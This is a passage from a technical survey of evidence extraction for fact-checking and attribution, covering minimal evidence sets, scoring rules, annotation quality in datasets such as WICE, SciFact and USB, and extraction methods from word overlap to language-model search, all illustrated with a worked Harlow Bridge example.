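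The proof also needs the number of facts in a generated sentence to grow without limit. WICE sentences have about three facts each, and such cases are easy in the proof's set-up. If every fact has a source sentence that verifies it on its own, a smallest set never needs more sentences than there are facts. Source sentences that verify the same facts are interchangeable, so with three facts there are only seven useful kinds of source sentence and at most 63 combinations of up to three kinds, however long the document is. Li and colleagues attribute their method's long running time to NP-hardness, but for sentences with few facts, the number of combinations that a model has to judge matters more.

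#### The assumption behind the proof

The set-up of the proof is idealized. Li and colleagues assume a perfect model that splits the claim into facts and then lists, for each source sentence on its own, which facts it verifies. For the Harlow Bridge, such a model would give this list:

| Source sentence | Designer born in Porto | Opened in 1931 |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | no | no |
| s2 | no | no |
| s3 | no | yes |
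| s4 | no | yes |
| s5 | yes | no |
| s6 | no | no |

Sentences s1 and s2 look as useless as s6 because neither verifies the birthplace alone. A program that relied on this list would recognize 24 of the 30 sufficient sets and two of the four minimal ones. Those two are the smallest sets, and the program would find them only because the source includes s5. Without s5, it would report that the source doesn't support the birthplace, although s1 and s2 together do.

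The hardness result still holds, because problems in which single sentences verify every fact are a special case of evidence extraction, and the general problem can't be easier than a special case. But standard methods for Set Cover may miss evidence when sentences support a fact jointly.

### Scoring when several sets are correct

If a claim has several valid evidence sets, comparing a system's answer with only one of them is unfair. Suppose the reference set for the Harlow Bridge claim is {s3, s5} and a system returns {s1, s2, s4}. The answer is minimal, but it shares no sentence with the reference set, so its precision and recall are both zero.

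Li and colleagues compare each answer with all the reference sets, in two ways. Under exact match, an answer is correct only if it is identical to one of them. Under best soft match, they find the reference set closest to the answer and calculate precision and recall against that one. Kamoi and colleagues had already used a rule of the second kind for WICE, taking the highest F1 over the reference sets. Li and colleagues choose the closest set by F0.5, a variant of F1 that gives more weight to precision:

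F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

They prefer precision because one valid set is enough to verify a claim, so adding unnecessary sentences should lower a system's score more than missing some of the alternative sets. The next table shows how five possible answers score against the four minimal sets for the Harlow Bridge.

| Answer | Sufficient? | Exact match | Best F1 | Best F0.5 |
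|---|---|---|---|---|
| s3, s5 | yes | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| s1, s2, s4 | yes | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| s3, s5, s6 | yes | no | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| s1, s2, s3, s4, s5 | yes | no | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| s1, s3 | no | no | 0.80 | 0.91 |

The last row shows a weakness of best soft match. The answer {s1, s3} gives no evidence about where the designer was born, yet it gets a higher F0.5 than {s3, s5, s6}, which supports everything and contains one irrelevant sentence. The second answer would serve a reader better. Exact match avoids this ranking only because it treats both answers as equally wrong. Neither measure directly tests whether an answer is sufficient, so it would be sensible to report sufficiency separately.

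Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) score sufficiency directly in *The Missing Complement*. They study coding agents, programs that use a language model to change software step by step, and ask what code an agent still needs to read before its next decision. For each decision, annotators list the requirements and the pieces of code that would meet each one. A result is complete only if it meets every requirement.

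The claim about the Harlow Bridge would have three requirements: a sentence identifying the designer (s1 or s5), a sentence giving the designer's birthplace (s2 or s5), and a sentence giving the opening date (s3 or s4). The 30 subsets that meet all three are exactly the sufficient sets, and annotators don't have to list them. {s1, s3} correctly fails because it doesn't give the birthplace.

On its own, this rule would also accept the whole document. Feng and colleagues therefore limit the size of the result, though they don't require it to be minimal. Their main score is the share of decisions for which the first k pieces returned meet every requirement.

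### Merging the reference sets

Several people often annotate the same claim in a dataset, and they may choose different evidence. Suppose one annotator marks {s3, s5}, another marks {s1, s2, s4}, and both sets are minimal. Their union is not minimal, because {s3, s5} still supports the claim after s1, s2 and s4 are removed. A model trained to reproduce the union learns to return all five sentences.

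Li and colleagues found that much of the earlier work on fact checking merged different annotators' evidence sets into one. They cite WICE as an example, although Kamoi and colleagues, who created it, kept the sets as separate references when they scored evidence. In the part of WICE that Li and colleagues used, the shortest reference set for each claim averaged 1.31 sentences and 37 words. The union of the sets averaged 2.78 sentences and 72 words, about twice as much to read.

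Joining minimal evidence sets for separate facts can also produce a set that is not minimal. Kamoi and colleagues built each sentence's reference sets by joining the sets for its subclaims in every combination. For the sentence "Ines Marr, who was born in Porto, designed the Harlow Bridge," one minimal set for the fact that she designed the bridge is {s1}, and one for her birthplace is {s5}. Their union is {s1, s5}, but s5 supports both facts by itself, so s1 is unnecessary.

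#### SciFact's instructions

*Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduced SciFact, a dataset of 1,409 claims about biomedical research that annotators checked against the abstracts of scientific papers. Li and colleagues call SciFact the only existing dataset whose annotators were instructed to provide sufficient, non-redundant and minimal evidence sets.

Wadden's *Evidence annotation guide* told annotators to remove a sentence from a set if the remaining sentences were still sufficient, and to record every set they could find in the abstract. The guide calls a sentence primary if it states a finding that verifies or contradicts the claim, and supplemental if it supplies necessary context, such as which patients or species the researchers studied. Annotators could use a primary sentence in only one set, but a supplemental sentence in several.

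One example in SciFact's annotation guide is the claim that aspirin reduces headaches in people genetically predisposed to migraines. A single sentence from the abstract's conclusion restates the claim. Two other sentences also support it together: one describes a trial of aspirin in such people, and the other reports that "the intervention" halved how often they had headaches. Wadden asked annotators to record both sets, "not just the obvious re-phrases." The instructions therefore require every sentence in a set to be necessary for that set to support the claim, but a set doesn't have to be the smallest one available.

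Of the 1,645 resulting sets, 1,542 contain one sentence, 92 contain two and 11 contain three. Having several sets is much more common than having long ones. Of the 995 claim-abstract pairs with evidence, 443 have more than one set.

SciFact's scoring is less strict than its instructions. A system returns one collection of sentences, which may merge several reference sets. At the abstract level, the evidence counts as correct if it contains a whole reference set, with a limit of three sentences. At the sentence level, a returned sentence counts as correct if it belongs to a reference set and the system also returned the rest of that set. The second rule penalizes sentences that belong to no reference set, but it doesn't penalize merging sets. If someone scored the Harlow Bridge example this way, returning s1 to s5 would earn full marks. Li and colleagues report that systems built for SciFact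 were also trained on the unions of reference sets.

When a second annotator checked 232 pairs, Cohen's kappa for the evidence was 0.71. But Wadden and colleagues calculated it from whether each sentence belonged to any set, so two annotators could agree perfectly by this measure and still disagree about which sentences belong together.

### How well annotators meet the standard

Annotators don't always choose minimal evidence sets, even when instructed to. According to Li and colleagues, they tend to select extra sentences for better context. In WICE, some annotators' sets include every sentence in another annotator's set for the same claim, plus others. If the smaller set is sufficient, the larger one isn't minimal.

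*User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (Alt, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 4.9 reference sets per claim in a sample of 200 WICE claims. The sets average 2.8 sentences, while the smallest set for each claim averages 2.0. Part of this difference may be legitimate, because a set longer than the smallest one can still be minimal, as {s1, s2, s3} is.

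Annotators also select too little evidence. When Thorne and colleagues checked 227 annotated examples from FEVER, most of the faulty ones had the right verdict but insufficient evidence. *CoverSynth* runs a similar test by having a reader model answer questions from the reference evidence alone. The model answered only 61% correctly for TechQA, whose questions and evidence came from people, though some of those failures may reflect the model's limitations rather than missing evidence.

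Finding every valid set is even harder. The expert check of FEVER showed that annotators overlook a lot of evidence when they have all of Wikipedia to search. For one difficult SciFact claim, Wadden's guide mentions six evidence sets in one abstract, but the published dataset has at most three for any claim and abstract.

Alt and colleagues inspected random samples from FEVER, WICE and a third dataset and came to the more optimistic conclusion that the reference sets were exhaustive. The difference may be due to how much text there was to search. The FEVER claims in their benchmark have an average of 12.8 candidate sentences each, and it is far easier to find every valid set among so few sentences than in an encyclopedia.

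Because references can be incomplete, Li and colleagues describe their own scores as agreement with annotators, which does not necessarily measure correctness.

### When an added sentence removes support

Li and colleagues assume that any larger set containing a minimal evidence set also supports the claim. In strict logic this is true, because a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added. This holds even when the new premises contradict the old ones, since contradictory premises entail every statement.

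When sufficiency is judged by what a typical reader would infer, however, adding a sentence to a sufficient set can make it insufficient. Suppose the Harlow Bridge source had a seventh sentence, s7: "City records show that the Harlow Bridge opened in 1932." A reader given only s3 and s5 would accept the generated sentence. A reader given s3, s5 and s7 would see two conflicting dates and might accept neither.

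If adding sentences can remove support, removing one sentence at a time is not always enough to test whether a set is minimal. A smaller part of the set might support the claim even though removing any single sentence leaves a set that does not. A stricter definition would require that no smaller part of the set supports the claim. The removal procedure can also fail at its first step, which checks whether the full source supports the claim, because a source that contradicts itself may not pass.

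Li and colleagues removed the SciFact claims that the evidence contradicted. Alt and colleagues call a list of sentences sufficient if some subset of it confirms or refutes the claim, so adding sentences can never make the list insufficient. But under this definition, a list containing s3, s5 and s7 would be sufficient both to confirm the generated sentence and to refute it. Their benchmark contains no such cases, and they leave conflicting evidence to future work.

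A minimal set shows that part of the source supports the statement, but it may hide that another part disagrees. A system that returns {s3, s5} has met the definition, but the reader never learns that s7 contradicts the statement. A system can address this by searching separately for contradicting sentences and labeling them.

### The case for keeping the standard

Alt and colleagues question whether readers benefit from a fixed, concise set. They had five computer science students check 100 claims in two ways. In one, a language model selected a set of evidence sentences and the students saw only those. In the other, GPT-4o ranked all the candidate sentences, and the students read down the list until they felt able to decide. With the ranked list, the students reached the right verdict on 94% of claims and could not decide on 5%, compared with 74% and 23% with the selected set.

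The study was small, but it is good evidence against trusting one automatic selection. It is weaker evidence against minimality, because the selected sets were far from minimal. With these sets, students read 3.85 sentences per claim, while the smallest sufficient sets averaged 1.88. Even so, the selected sets often lacked necessary evidence. With the ranked list, students read 2.48 sentences per claim. Alt and colleagues suggest that people like to read slightly more than the minimum to be confident, but some of the extra reading may instead have come from rankings that put an unneeded sentence too early.

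Their alternative still depends on the smallest sufficient set, because they score a ranking by how many more sentences than that set contains a reader must read to have enough evidence. If a ranking of the Harlow Bridge sentences begins s3, s6, s5, the reader has enough after three sentences when two would have been possible. The score is 1 / (3 − 2 + 1), or 0.5.

Removing redundant sentences also seems to lose little information. Li and colleagues gave a language model the human-annotated evidence for WICE claims and asked it to write a claim that the evidence fully supported. They compared each generated claim with the original using ROUGE-L, which measures shared word sequences. The score was 0.259 with the smallest reference sets and 0.267 with the unions, which were almost twice as long.

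Removing a necessary piece of evidence can make a language model's decisions less precise. In a test of 52 programming decisions, Feng and colleagues replaced one required piece of code in a complete set with other code. When two language models then chose which code to change, their precision fell by 11 to 12 percentage points.

Minimality also has the advantage that anyone can check it without knowing every other valid set. If adding sentences never removes support, checking a set of n sentences takes n + 1 judgments, one that the full set is sufficient and one for each sentence that the set is insufficient without it. The set {s3, s5} therefore takes three judgments. To confirm that a set is also a smallest one, a checker has to rule out every smaller set of sentences in the source.

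It is therefore reasonable to require that an evidence set be minimal and, among minimal sets, to prefer smaller ones. A system that returns {s1, s2, s3} in the Harlow Bridge example has made no error, although {s3, s5} would give the reader one fewer sentence to read. If readers want more context or a second source, a system can show those sentences next to the evidence set and label them as additional.

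## Methods for finding the supporting sentences

Methods for finding evidence differ mainly in what they compare. The simplest count the words or names that a source sentence shares with the generated sentence. Others compare the meanings of two sentences at a time, have a language model read the source and pick the supporting sentences, or test groups of sentences together. This section starts with the data from USB because several of these methods can be compared on it.

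### The USB data

Krishna and colleagues took Wikipedia articles from July 2022 and treated the introduction of each as a summary of the rest. For each introductory sentence, paid workers marked the evidence they found in the body of the article. They deleted any unsupported text from the introduction, about 22% of the words. The collection has 1,988 annotated documents, of which 1,514 are biographies. The others cover schools, disasters, companies, landmarks and newspapers.

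Krishna and colleagues had trouble finding good annotators. Of the 174 people who took their qualifying test, 28 passed, and many of those did worse on the real task. After 300 documents, the team kept only the best three. They also trained a model to predict which words lacked support, and used it to pick about a fifth of the summary sentences for a second check.

Only one worker annotated each document in USB, so each summary sentence has one reference set, and the dataset has no measure of how often two people would agree. If the annotator of the Harlow Bridge source had marked {s3, s5}, a system that returned the equally good {s4, s5} would get an F1 of 0.5. Evidence in USB is also often spread out, since 27% of summary sentences have four or more marked source sentences.

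### Word overlap

Researchers normally use the ROUGE-L score to grade summaries. It measures the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. In its balanced form, the score is twice the length of that series divided by the total number of words in both texts. The generated sentence about the Harlow Bridge has 12 words and s3 has six, all of which appear in the generated sentence in the same order. The score for s3 is therefore 2 × 6 / 18, or 0.67. The table gives the scores for all six source sentences and the number of names and dates that each shares with the generated sentence.

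| Source sentence | ROUGE-L | Shared names and dates |
|---|---|---|
| s1: Ines Marr designed the Harlow Bridge. | 0.33 | 1 |
| s2: Marr was born in Porto. | 0.47 | 1 |
| s3: The Harlow Bridge opened in 1931. | 0.67 | 2 |
| s4: Work on the Harlow Bridge began in 1929, and it opened two years later. | 0.38 | 1 |
| s5: The Porto-born designer of the Harlow Bridge, Ines Marr, chose a steel arch. | 0.23 | 2 |
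| s6: Repairs closed it in 1974. | 0.12 | 0 |

A common rule is to take the highest-scoring sentence, which here is s3, but s3 does not mention the designer. Taking the top two adds s2, but the pair is still insufficient because neither sentence connects Marr with the bridge. Sentence s5 belongs to both of the smallest sufficient sets, yet it ranks fifth because it is long and "Porto-born designer" puts the words it shares with the claim in a different order.

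Search engines often use BM25, a more refined word count that gives more weight to rare words and corrects for length. Like ROUGE-L, it can give a high score to a sentence that contradicts the claim if the wording is similar.

Word overlap is more useful for discarding sentences than for choosing them. Before running their method on WICE, Li and colleagues removed every candidate sentence that shared no word stem with the claim. This removed 55.6% of the candidates but affected only 6.7% of the reference sets. Overlap is also still used as a baseline. *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?* (2025) compares language models with a method that marks the stretches of text that also occur in the claim.

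### Shared names

Another method counts only the names and dates that a source sentence shares with the generated sentence, because these account for much of what makes a statement specific. It works well in the Harlow Bridge example, where s3 and s5 each share two, more than any other sentence, and together form a smallest supporting set.

That success depends on what else the source contains. The sentence "Marr showed drawings of the Harlow Bridge in Porto in 1931" would share all three but support neither fact. The method also misses sentences, such as s6, that refer to their subject with a pronoun.

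This method should do well on USB. Krishna and colleagues kept only articles in which more than 75% of the introductory sentences shared a name with the body, and their annotation tool highlighted the shared names. Annotators may therefore have found evidence with matching names more easily than evidence without them.

### Trained alignment

A system can learn from examples which passages express the same information, instead of counting matches. Ernst, Shapira and colleagues (2020) built such a system, SuperPAL, in *Summary-Source Proposition-level Alignment*. It first divides the summary and the source into propositions, each consisting of a verb and the words that belong to it. A language model already trained on entailment then estimates the probability that a proposition from the summary matches one from the source.

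Ernst and colleagues obtained most of their training data from old evaluations of summarization systems. Experts had linked passages in human-written summaries to passages with the same content in machine-written ones. Many of the systems had copied sentences from the source documents, so the researchers could follow each link back to the source. This produced 23,492 matching pairs, to which they added about 220,000 pairs that did not match. In a sample of 80 supposed matches, 11% were wrong.

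Training on such pairs helps with reworded facts. One example pairs a summary's statement that a US House resolution criticized Hun Sen's regime with a source sentence about "criticisms of its leader in the U.S. Congress". The two full sentences have a ROUGE-L of 20.40 on a 100-point scale. Comparing only the matching propositions raises the score to just 21.05, because the wording still differs.

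SuperPAL makes many errors even on news. *Controlled Text Reduction* (2022) compares its choices with passages that people highlighted by hand and reports a word-level F1 of 65.24. SuperPAL also judges only one pair of propositions at a time. Sentences s1 and s2 together establish that the designer of the Harlow Bridge was born in Porto, but neither alone matches that fact, so a pairwise system that works correctly should reject both.

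Krishna and colleagues compared word overlap, shared names and SuperPAL as sources of training labels. They used each method to mark evidence in the USB training documents, trained Flan-T5-Large on each set of labels, and tested the resulting models against the human annotations.

| Source of the training labels | F1 on human-labeled test data |
|---|---|
| Word overlap (ROUGE-L) | 40.9 |
| Shared names | 47.0 |
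| SuperPAL | 53.8 |
| 5% of the human labels | 70.9 |
| All the human labels | 77.7 |

Five percent of the 765 training documents is about 38. Training on annotators' labels for those 38 worked better than training on automatic labels for twenty times as many. The figures don't measure how well each method would do if it chose the evidence itself, because a trained model can avoid repeating some of the errors in its labels. The word-overlap rule was also at a disadvantage because it marked only one source sentence for each summary sentence, which teaches a model to return one even when the annotators marked four.

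### Entailment scores for single sentences

Entailment models fit the definition of support more closely. A system can use one to score each source sentence by the probability that the claim follows from it, then return the highest-scoring sentences.

Kamoi and colleagues used the same idea to judge whole articles. They cut each article into pieces, scored every piece and kept the highest score. The pieces were either single sentences or chunks of up to 256 tokens (words or parts of words), which is room for about 18 WICE sentences. With the same model, T5-3B, the size of the piece made a large difference:

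| Claims judged | Accuracy with single sentences | Accuracy with chunks |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences | 41.9% | 75.1% |
| Subclaims | 71.8% | 79.6% |
| Whole sentences, after training on WICE | 62.8% | 79.1% |
| Subclaims, after training on WICE | 77.3% | 85.0% |

The gap is widest when the claim is a whole sentence. A sentence with three facts may draw on three places in an article, and then no single source sentence entails all of it. Splitting the sentence into subclaims solves much of that problem, but chunks still do better, presumably because some subclaims also need several source sentences or need context to be clear. Further training narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The drawback of chunks is that a reader who receives 18 sentences still has to find the one or two that matter.

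All the scoring methods also need a rule for how many sentences to select. A fixed number is too many for some claims and too few for others, while a cutoff score that works for one kind of document may fail for another. Alt and colleagues rank the sentences and let the reader decide. Alternatively, a small classifier can use features such as a generated sentence's length and readability to predict in advance whether it needs no source, one source or several. The system can then skip sentences that need none and run the more computationally demanding search for pairs only for those that need it.

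Predicting whether a statement needs a source cannot show that support is missing. An invented statement about the Harlow Bridge looks just like a true one, so the classifier would label it as needing a source, and a system that always returns the most similar sentence would return an irrelevant sentence. To detect missing support, a system has to compare the statement with the source and be able to return no sentence.

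### Direct prompting and fine-tuning

A language model can read the whole source at once, so in principle it can detect that s1 and s2 support the claim together. The usual procedure is to number the source sentences and ask the model for the numbers of those that support the claim.

GPT-3.5 did poorly in early tests on USB in 2023, with an F1 of 26.8 when its prompt included four worked examples. Two open models with 13 billion parameters, Llama and Vicuna, did worse, scoring 5.6 and 6.7. Flan-T5-XL, a much smaller model than GPT-3.5, scored 79.2 after Krishna and colleagues fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the USB annotations.

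Some of that gap may reflect the habits of a few annotators. The fine-tuned model was trained on 765 documents they had marked, while GPT-3.5 was given four examples. In another USB task, writing a summary on a given topic, Flan-T5-XL also came closer to the reference texts, but human judges preferred GPT-3.5's summaries 85% of the time. Krishna and colleagues did not have judges compare the evidence the models selected.

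Models can also select too many sentences. When Li and colleagues asked PaLM 2-L, a Google model from 2023, for the best minimal and non-redundant group of sentences, it returned an average of 6.81 sentences per WICE claim, about five times as many as the shortest reference sets contain.

#### Instructions and copied passages

*A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* (Amar, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) treats evidence extraction as one case of "instruction-guided content selection". A model receives documents and a plain-language instruction, such as to select the sentences that support or refute a claim, and copies out the passages that satisfy it. The paper's benchmark puts six existing datasets into this format. The two that concern evidence are SciFact and a collection of news articles in which the model must find support for a single proposition.

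A model that copies out the supporting text can select part of a sentence, but models sometimes drop words, paraphrase or invent text. Amar and colleagues therefore replaced any inexact copy with the source passage that needed the fewest edits to match it. They also found that models selected too little text when both the input and the expected output were long. Prompting with one document at a time worked better overall, although the model then can't combine evidence from different documents when selecting text.

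To create more training data, they had GPT-4 write instructions for a wide range of documents, and had three language models select the passages. This produced 12,490 examples for about $550. The benefit depended on whether human labels for the task were also available:

- **SciFact, with human labels.** Llama-3-8B, a small open model, scored 66.0 after training on the SciFact labels and 72.1 when the synthetic examples were added. GPT-4, which had only a prompt, scored 58.6.
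- **News propositions, without human labels.** The small model reached at most 35.6 after training on the synthetic examples, while GPT-4 scored 50.1.

The SciFact result, like USB's, shows that a small model trained on the right labels can beat a much larger one given only a prompt. The news result shows how much of that advantage comes from having labels for the particular task.

#### Training with rewards

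*GenProve* (2026) trains a model to identify the source sentences for each part of an answer as it writes. The training dataset, ReFInE, is built from an existing collection of questions, documents and long answers. GPT-4o proposed the supporting sentences for each answer sentence, and human experts checked them.

Qwen3-8B, an open model, first learned to imitate 12,540 annotated answers. It then wrote several answers to each new question and received a reward for each based on how closely its text resembled the reference answer and on the F1 of its evidence. The final model had an evidence F1 of 51.2. With prompting alone, GLM-4.5 scored 44.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro 42.9, the original Qwen3-8B 32.5 and GPT-5 17.9.

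This strict scoring favors a model trained on the data. A choice counts only if the document, the sentence and the type of relation all match the reference. A model that finds the right sentence still gets no credit if it labels a close paraphrase as compression and the reference label is quotation. GPT-5's low score is therefore weak evidence that it cannot find supporting sentences.

Most of the improvement came from the first stage, imitation, which alone gave the model an F1 of 50.5. Adding the rewards raised it by less than a point. Rewarding only the evidence raised F1 to 60.3 but made the answers worse. All the models did better at tracing quotations than inferences, and word overlap also helps most with quotations.

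### Retrieval before the model's choice

A long source gives a model many chances to choose the wrong sentence. Retrieval can reduce the number of sentences it has to consider. A method that needs little computation picks a few dozen candidates, and a language model chooses among them. Zhu and colleagues tested this in TROVE, where single English documents average 637 sentences.

They built the reference annotations in three steps:

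1. Three retrieval methods each picked the ten source sentences closest to a target sentence. One used BM25, another looked for long shared series of words, and the third compared numerical representations of meaning. Zhu and colleagues kept the candidates that at least two methods had picked.
2. GPT-4o selected the true sources from these candidates and labeled how each related to the target sentence.
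3. Eight graduate students checked GPT-4o's choices and searched the documents for anything it had missed. They spent about 510 hours on 5,199 target sentences in English and Chinese.

A second person annotated 10% of the examples. Annotators agreed less consistently on whether GPT-4o's choices needed correction (Fleiss' kappa of 0.44 to 0.70) than on which sentences were the sources.

Zhu and colleagues tested 11 language models with and without retrieval. In their main result, Gemini 1.5 Pro's F1 rose from 9.6 to 51.2 when retrieval came first. This F1 averages the scores for finding the source sentences and for naming the relation. The table also gives the score for finding the sentences alone, averaged over target sentences.

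| Model | Overall F1, direct | Overall F1, with retrieval | Finding sentences, direct | Finding sentences, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6 | 51.2 | 13.1 | 64.9 |
| GPT-4o | 44.9 | 49.0 | 57.2 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.0 | 40.7 | 36.1 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.0 | 39.8 | 49.8 | 51.9 |

Retrieval improved Gemini's results much more than those of the other strong models, so Gemini is a poor guide to what retrieval usually adds. Without retrieval, its precision and recall were both about 13%. It may have mixed up sentences in the long inputs, but the experiment can't confirm this. For GPT-4o, retrieval raised precision from 59% to 73% and left recall at 55%. With the shorter list, it chose fewer irrelevant sentences but didn't find more of the relevant ones.

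The test also favors retrieval to some extent. The same methods supplied candidates to both the annotators and the models, so sentences that those methods tend to miss were less likely to enter the reference sets. The students' own search reduced this bias. The combined candidate list contains only about 77% of the reference sentences, which suggests that the students added many from outside it. This also limits recall to about 77% for any model that chooses only from the list. GPT-4o had a further advantage because it helped write the annotations it was tested against.

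#### Reading a whole paper

A test from August 2026 suggests that newer models depend less on retrieval. In *Understanding before verifying*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) checked whether scientific papers correctly represented the work they cited. For each of the 1,444 citations in their data, human experts marked the relevant sentences in the cited paper, usually about seven.

One study compared a conventional search with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The conventional search used BM25 to find up to 1,000 candidate sentences. A smaller model then scored each one separately against the claim, and the system kept the top 25. GPT-5-mini received every sentence of the cited paper at once and could return at most ten.

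| Method | Recall, original claim | F1, original claim | Recall, rewritten claim | F1, rewritten claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 and separate scoring | 37.9 | 16.6 | 45.4 | 19.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 50.1 | 46.0 | 64.4 | 61.7 |

The F1 scores exaggerate the difference because the conventional search returned 25 sentences when about seven were correct, which kept its precision below roughly 30%. Recall is a fairer comparison. The conventional search should have had higher recall because it returned more sentences, but GPT-5-mini still found more of the evidence while returning fewer than half as many. He and colleagues didn't test GPT-5-mini on a shortened list of sentences, so retrieval might have improved its results further.

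Rewriting the claim raised GPT-5-mini's recall by about 14 percentage points, slightly more than the 12 points gained by replacing the conventional search with GPT-5-mini. A sentence in a scientific paper often mixes a cited study's findings with the citing author's own comments. GPT-5-mini also does the rewriting, keeping only what the cited study should support and making "The study" the subject. Unlike Claim-Split, this step keeps separate findings in one sentence, joined with "and".

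The better evidence also helped the nine classifiers that He and colleagues trained to judge whether a citation was accurate. Their average F1 was 0.439 with the evidence that GPT-5-mini found for the original claims, no better than the 0.444 with only the cited paper's abstract. It rose to 0.551 with the evidence found for the rewritten claims, about the same as the 0.550 with the sentences experts had marked. The experts' sets contained some redundant sentences, so this result is more about whether evidence is useful than whether it is minimal. GPT-5-mini is also far from the strongest model of late 2026, and larger models may well do better.

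### Searching over combinations

None of the methods so far checks that the chosen sentences are sufficient together. Li and colleagues designed one that does. It uses a language model as a judge, which reads a claim and a group of source sentences and decides whether the group supports the claim fully, partially or not at all. The search starts with single sentences and builds larger groups only when it needs them:

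1. Judge each source sentence by itself.
2. If any sentence fully supports the claim, return it and stop.
3. Otherwise, discard the sentences that give no support and merge those that give partial support into pairs. Before each merge, ask the model whether the two are redundant, and skip the pair if they are.
4. Judge each pair, then continue with larger groups in the same way, stopping at the first size at which a group fully supports the claim or at a preset limit.

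If several groups of the same size succeed, the method returns the one in which the judge has the most confidence.

Two assumptions justify the shortcuts. The first is that adding sentences to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient, so the search doesn't need to extend a group that already gives full support. The second is that every part of a smallest sufficient set gives partial support, so the search can drop any group that gives none. The search therefore needs to merge only groups that give partial support.

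In the Harlow Bridge example, the judge might find that s3, s4 and s5 each give partial support and that s1, s2 and s6 give none. The three partially supporting sentences form three pairs. The redundancy check removes {s3, s4} because both sentences give the opening date, and the judge accepts {s3, s5} and {s4, s5}. The search takes eight judgments of support and three redundancy checks, whereas testing every sentence and every pair would take 21 judgments.

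Without s5 in the source, the smallest sets become {s1, s2, s3} and {s1, s2, s4}. Because the judge has already dropped s1 and s2, the search finds neither set. By Li and colleagues' definition, s1 and s2 both give partial support because they belong to a smallest set, but a judge given only "Marr was born in Porto" cannot detect this. The method can combine sentences that each contribute a fact, but it may discard sentences that support a fact only together.

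This problem could be serious. In their own tests, the judge recognized 61% of the partially supporting groups on WICE but only four out of 42 on SciFact. The overall scores hardly reflect this weakness because most SciFact reference sets contain only one sentence.

#### Results

Li and colleagues tested the method on 528 WICE subclaims and 268 SciFact examples, all with PaLM 2-L. They compared it with direct prompting and with a version that judges only single sentences and, if none is sufficient, returns all the partially supporting ones. A variant also removes sentences that the redundancy check flags. They measured exact-match precision, the share of returned sets that are identical to a reference set.

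| Method | WICE | SciFact | Sentences returned, WICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 0.456 | 0.243 | 6.81 |
| Single sentences | 0.568 | 0.479 | 3.20 |
| Single sentences, redundancy removed | 0.570 | 0.479 | 2.45 |
| Merging | 0.640 | 0.591 | 1.29 |

Merging beat direct prompting by 18.4 percentage points on WICE and 34.8 on SciFact, and Li and colleagues report the same gains in the version published in May 2025. More than half of each gain comes from breaking the task into small judgments, since it was already present when the judge assessed only single sentences. Searching over combinations adds another 7 points on WICE and 11 on SciFact. The comparison with direct prompting is somewhat uneven because the judge received worked examples and the direct prompt contained none.

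The soft-match scores, which give credit for partly correct sets, are harder to interpret. Direct prompting has a soft-match precision of 0.176 on WICE, well below its exact-match precision of 0.456. That would be impossible if both were averages over claims, because every exact match has a soft-match precision of 1. The most likely explanation is that the soft-match score pools the sentences from all the claims, so a few very long answers dominate it. For example, if a system answers one claim with the single correct sentence and another with nine wrong ones, its exact-match precision is 0.5 and its pooled precision is 0.1. The paper doesn't describe how it averages the scores, so the exact-match scores are safer to compare.

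Soft-match recall suggests a drawback to merging, which scores lowest of the four methods on both datasets, with 0.423 on WICE and 0.352 on SciFact. A method that returns about one sentence per claim will miss evidence whenever the reference set contains more.

Li and colleagues consider the search too slow for everyday use and recommend it for building datasets. Applying the one-at-a-time removal procedure to a set proposed by another method requires fewer judgments. For a list of ten sentences, the most that GPT-5-mini could return, it takes 11 judgments, including the initial check that the full list is sufficient.

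## Why evidence spread over several sentences is hard to find

Without s5, the merging search misses the evidence for the designer's birthplace, because it discards s1 ("Ines Marr designed the Harlow Bridge") and s2 ("Marr was born in Porto") before trying them together. Neither sentence states that the designer of the Harlow Bridge was born in Porto, but together they imply it. This is an example of joint support, in which several source sentences together support a fact that none of them supports alone.

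Sentences s3 and s5 also work together, but they are easier to find. Each supports one complete fact, so a system that splits the generated sentence into facts can look for each source sentence separately. Splitting doesn't help with s1 and s2, because the designer's birthplace is already a single fact.

Joint support often arises when a text describes someone or something without naming it. *CURATOR* (Dasgupta, Parikh and Gangadharaiah, 2026) gives the example of a question about the river in the city that hosted the 2012 Summer Olympics. One passage states that London hosted the games, and another states that the Thames flows through London. The passage about the Thames looks irrelevant until the reader knows that the city is London.

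It is hard to say how common joint support is. Krishna and colleagues had four or more marked source sentences for 27% of summary sentences. As an estimate of joint support, that figure could be too high, because each marked sentence may support a different fact, or too low, because joint support needs only two sentences.

### Why a discarded sentence is lost for good

The merging search would lose s2 even with a more accurate judge. On its own, "Marr was born in Porto" doesn't support the fact, since Marr could be anyone, so the judge would be right to reject it. Once s2 is no longer a candidate, no later step can recover {s1, s2}.

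A more lenient judge could keep any sentence that might matter, but s2 alone doesn't distinguish Marr from anyone else born in Porto. If the source were a history of the city, the judge would have to keep dozens of sentences about birthplaces, and the search would have to try them all.

One solution is to let the model that judges each passage see the other candidates. Dasgupta and colleagues compared ways of doing this with a small model that scores passages as relevant or irrelevant. Scoring each passage with all the others in view found more evidence than scoring it alone or scoring all the passages in a single pass. When the evidence was limited to 512 tokens, this method found 31.7% of what annotators had marked, compared with 27.6% for the single pass. It also took 20 seconds per question instead of 0.9, because the model reread the whole text for every passage.

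Dasgupta and colleagues then trained the single-pass version on groups of 8 to 128 candidates. It found 36.6% of the evidence and still took only 0.9 seconds. These questions came from a dataset used in the training, and most of them have many separate answers, so the improvement is not specific to joint support.

### Splitting a fact around an unnamed person

The other solution is to change what the judge looks for by splitting the fact about the designer into "x designed the Harlow Bridge" and "x was born in Porto", where x is a person the source must identify. Sentence s1 supports the first part if x is Ines Marr, and s2 supports the second if x is Marr. A judge that reads one sentence at a time can now keep both sentences.

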